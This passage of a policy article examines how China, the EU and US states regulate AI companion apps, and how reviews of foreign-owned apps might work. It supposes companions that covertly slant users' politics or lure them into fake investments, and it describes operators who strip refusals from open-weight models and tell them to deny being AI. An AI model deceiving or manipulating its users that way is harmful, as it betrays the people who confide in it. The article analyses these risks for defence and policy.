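China's rules on AI companions apply only to services offered to the public inside China. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted that the earlier draft also left out products aimed at users overseas. A Chinese company can therefore sell foreigners a companion that it could not legally offer at home.

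### European and American law

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025, and the ban applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU. It covers AI systems whose subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them into a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not this ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

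A companion that talks somebody into a fake investment seems to meet this definition. One that gradually turns its users against military aid to Ukraine may not, because a prosecutor would have to identify a decision each user would not otherwise have made, and show that the decision did significant harm. The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't listed, and lawyers could dispute whether it counts as a social situation.

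In the United States, most of the new laws come from the states. In the first seven months of 2026, legislators in more than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills, and 16 states passed one, according to JCOTS. New York and California, which acted in 2025, both require companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also lets users sue if a violation injures them. The two states' disclosure rules differ in how often providers must repeat the disclosure.

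| Law | When the provider must tell users it is an AI | In force |
|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start, then at least every three hours | November 2025 |
| California | If a reasonable person would take it for a human; at least every three hours for known minors | January 2026 |
| China | In every case, and again at signs of over-dependence | July 2026 |
| EU | Unless it is obvious | August 2026 |

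The EU AI Act also requires publishers to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An influence operation would ignore this rule or have a fake institute it had set up claim editorial responsibility.

American states have concentrated on suicide, delusions and dependence, and ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors. JCOTS attributes some of this focus to a White House order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. A hostile foreign government would usually be more interested in adults, who can vote and hold security clearances. Neither New York nor California requires a companion service to reveal who owns it or whether it has political instructions.

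JCOTS accepts that the evidence on harm is incomplete but still wants Virginia to legislate, partly because companies' voluntary commitments did little to reduce the harms of social media. It recommends regulating design features instead of content and requiring companies to disclose more about their products. Those disclosures would also help anyone looking for a hostile operator, since outsiders currently cannot independently verify companies' safety tests.

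### Companion apps from rival states

FDD's proposed security review would begin with the Federal Trade Commission, which would share what it learns about companion apps' data handling, design and personas with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. FDD doesn't propose a ban and explicitly rejects copying China's system, but the review would have little force unless the government could restrict an app that failed it.

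In America, any restriction would have to comply with the First Amendment. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Americans therefore have some right to receive a foreign government's views, and the same protection could cover an AI companion that openly defended Beijing's position on Taiwan. But in January 2025 the Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court relied on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China, not on the danger of propaganda.

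The TikTok ruling suggests that the government would do better to justify restrictions by the risk of spying, which is also the more practical threat. However, the law at issue may not cover AI companions, because it applies to apps on which users see one another's content, and conversations with a companion are private.

Another objection to reviewing these apps is privacy. Agencies could review an app's ownership and data storage without reading any chats, but to find a hidden slant they would need test accounts or real conversations. Test accounts are clearly better, because reading real conversations would give the FBI the same confidences that the review is meant to protect from a Chinese ministry. However, test accounts would miss an operator who slants conversations only for chosen users.

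A ban would also take away something that comforts people. Users who mourned GPT-4o lost one model but could still talk to its successor, whereas users of a banned app might lose the companion and every record of it. The government could soften this by giving notice and letting users export their chats. A label naming the country of the app's owner would be milder and leave the choice to users. Nobody seems to have tested whether users who are already attached would heed it, and a hostile owner could hide behind a company registered elsewhere.

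Ownership reviews would also miss many risks. An American company can pass one even if it builds its AI companion on a Chinese open-weight model, and the servers of a company from a friendly country may be as easy to hack as any others.

### Models that nobody supervises

None of these safeguards has much effect on an altered open-weight model running on a private computer. The operator can remove its refusals, keep every transcript, and instruct the model to deny being an AI. There is no account to ban, and disclosure laws have little effect on someone regulators can't identify.

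Developers of open-weight models could try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. This makes sense for methods of building weapons, which appear in comparatively few texts. It would hardly work for persuasion or affection, because models learn both from ordinary letters, novels and arguments, and a model trained without such texts would be useless for conversation.

The remaining defences lie outside the model. Propaganda has to spread through social networks or websites, a companion app usually needs an app store, and a fraudster has to move the victim's money through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. Each of these businesses can act without knowing which model wrote the messages. Whether the victim has been texting with a trafficked worker or a model such as Llama, a bank that delays a large first payment to an unknown investment platform gives them time to ask somebody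 else about it.
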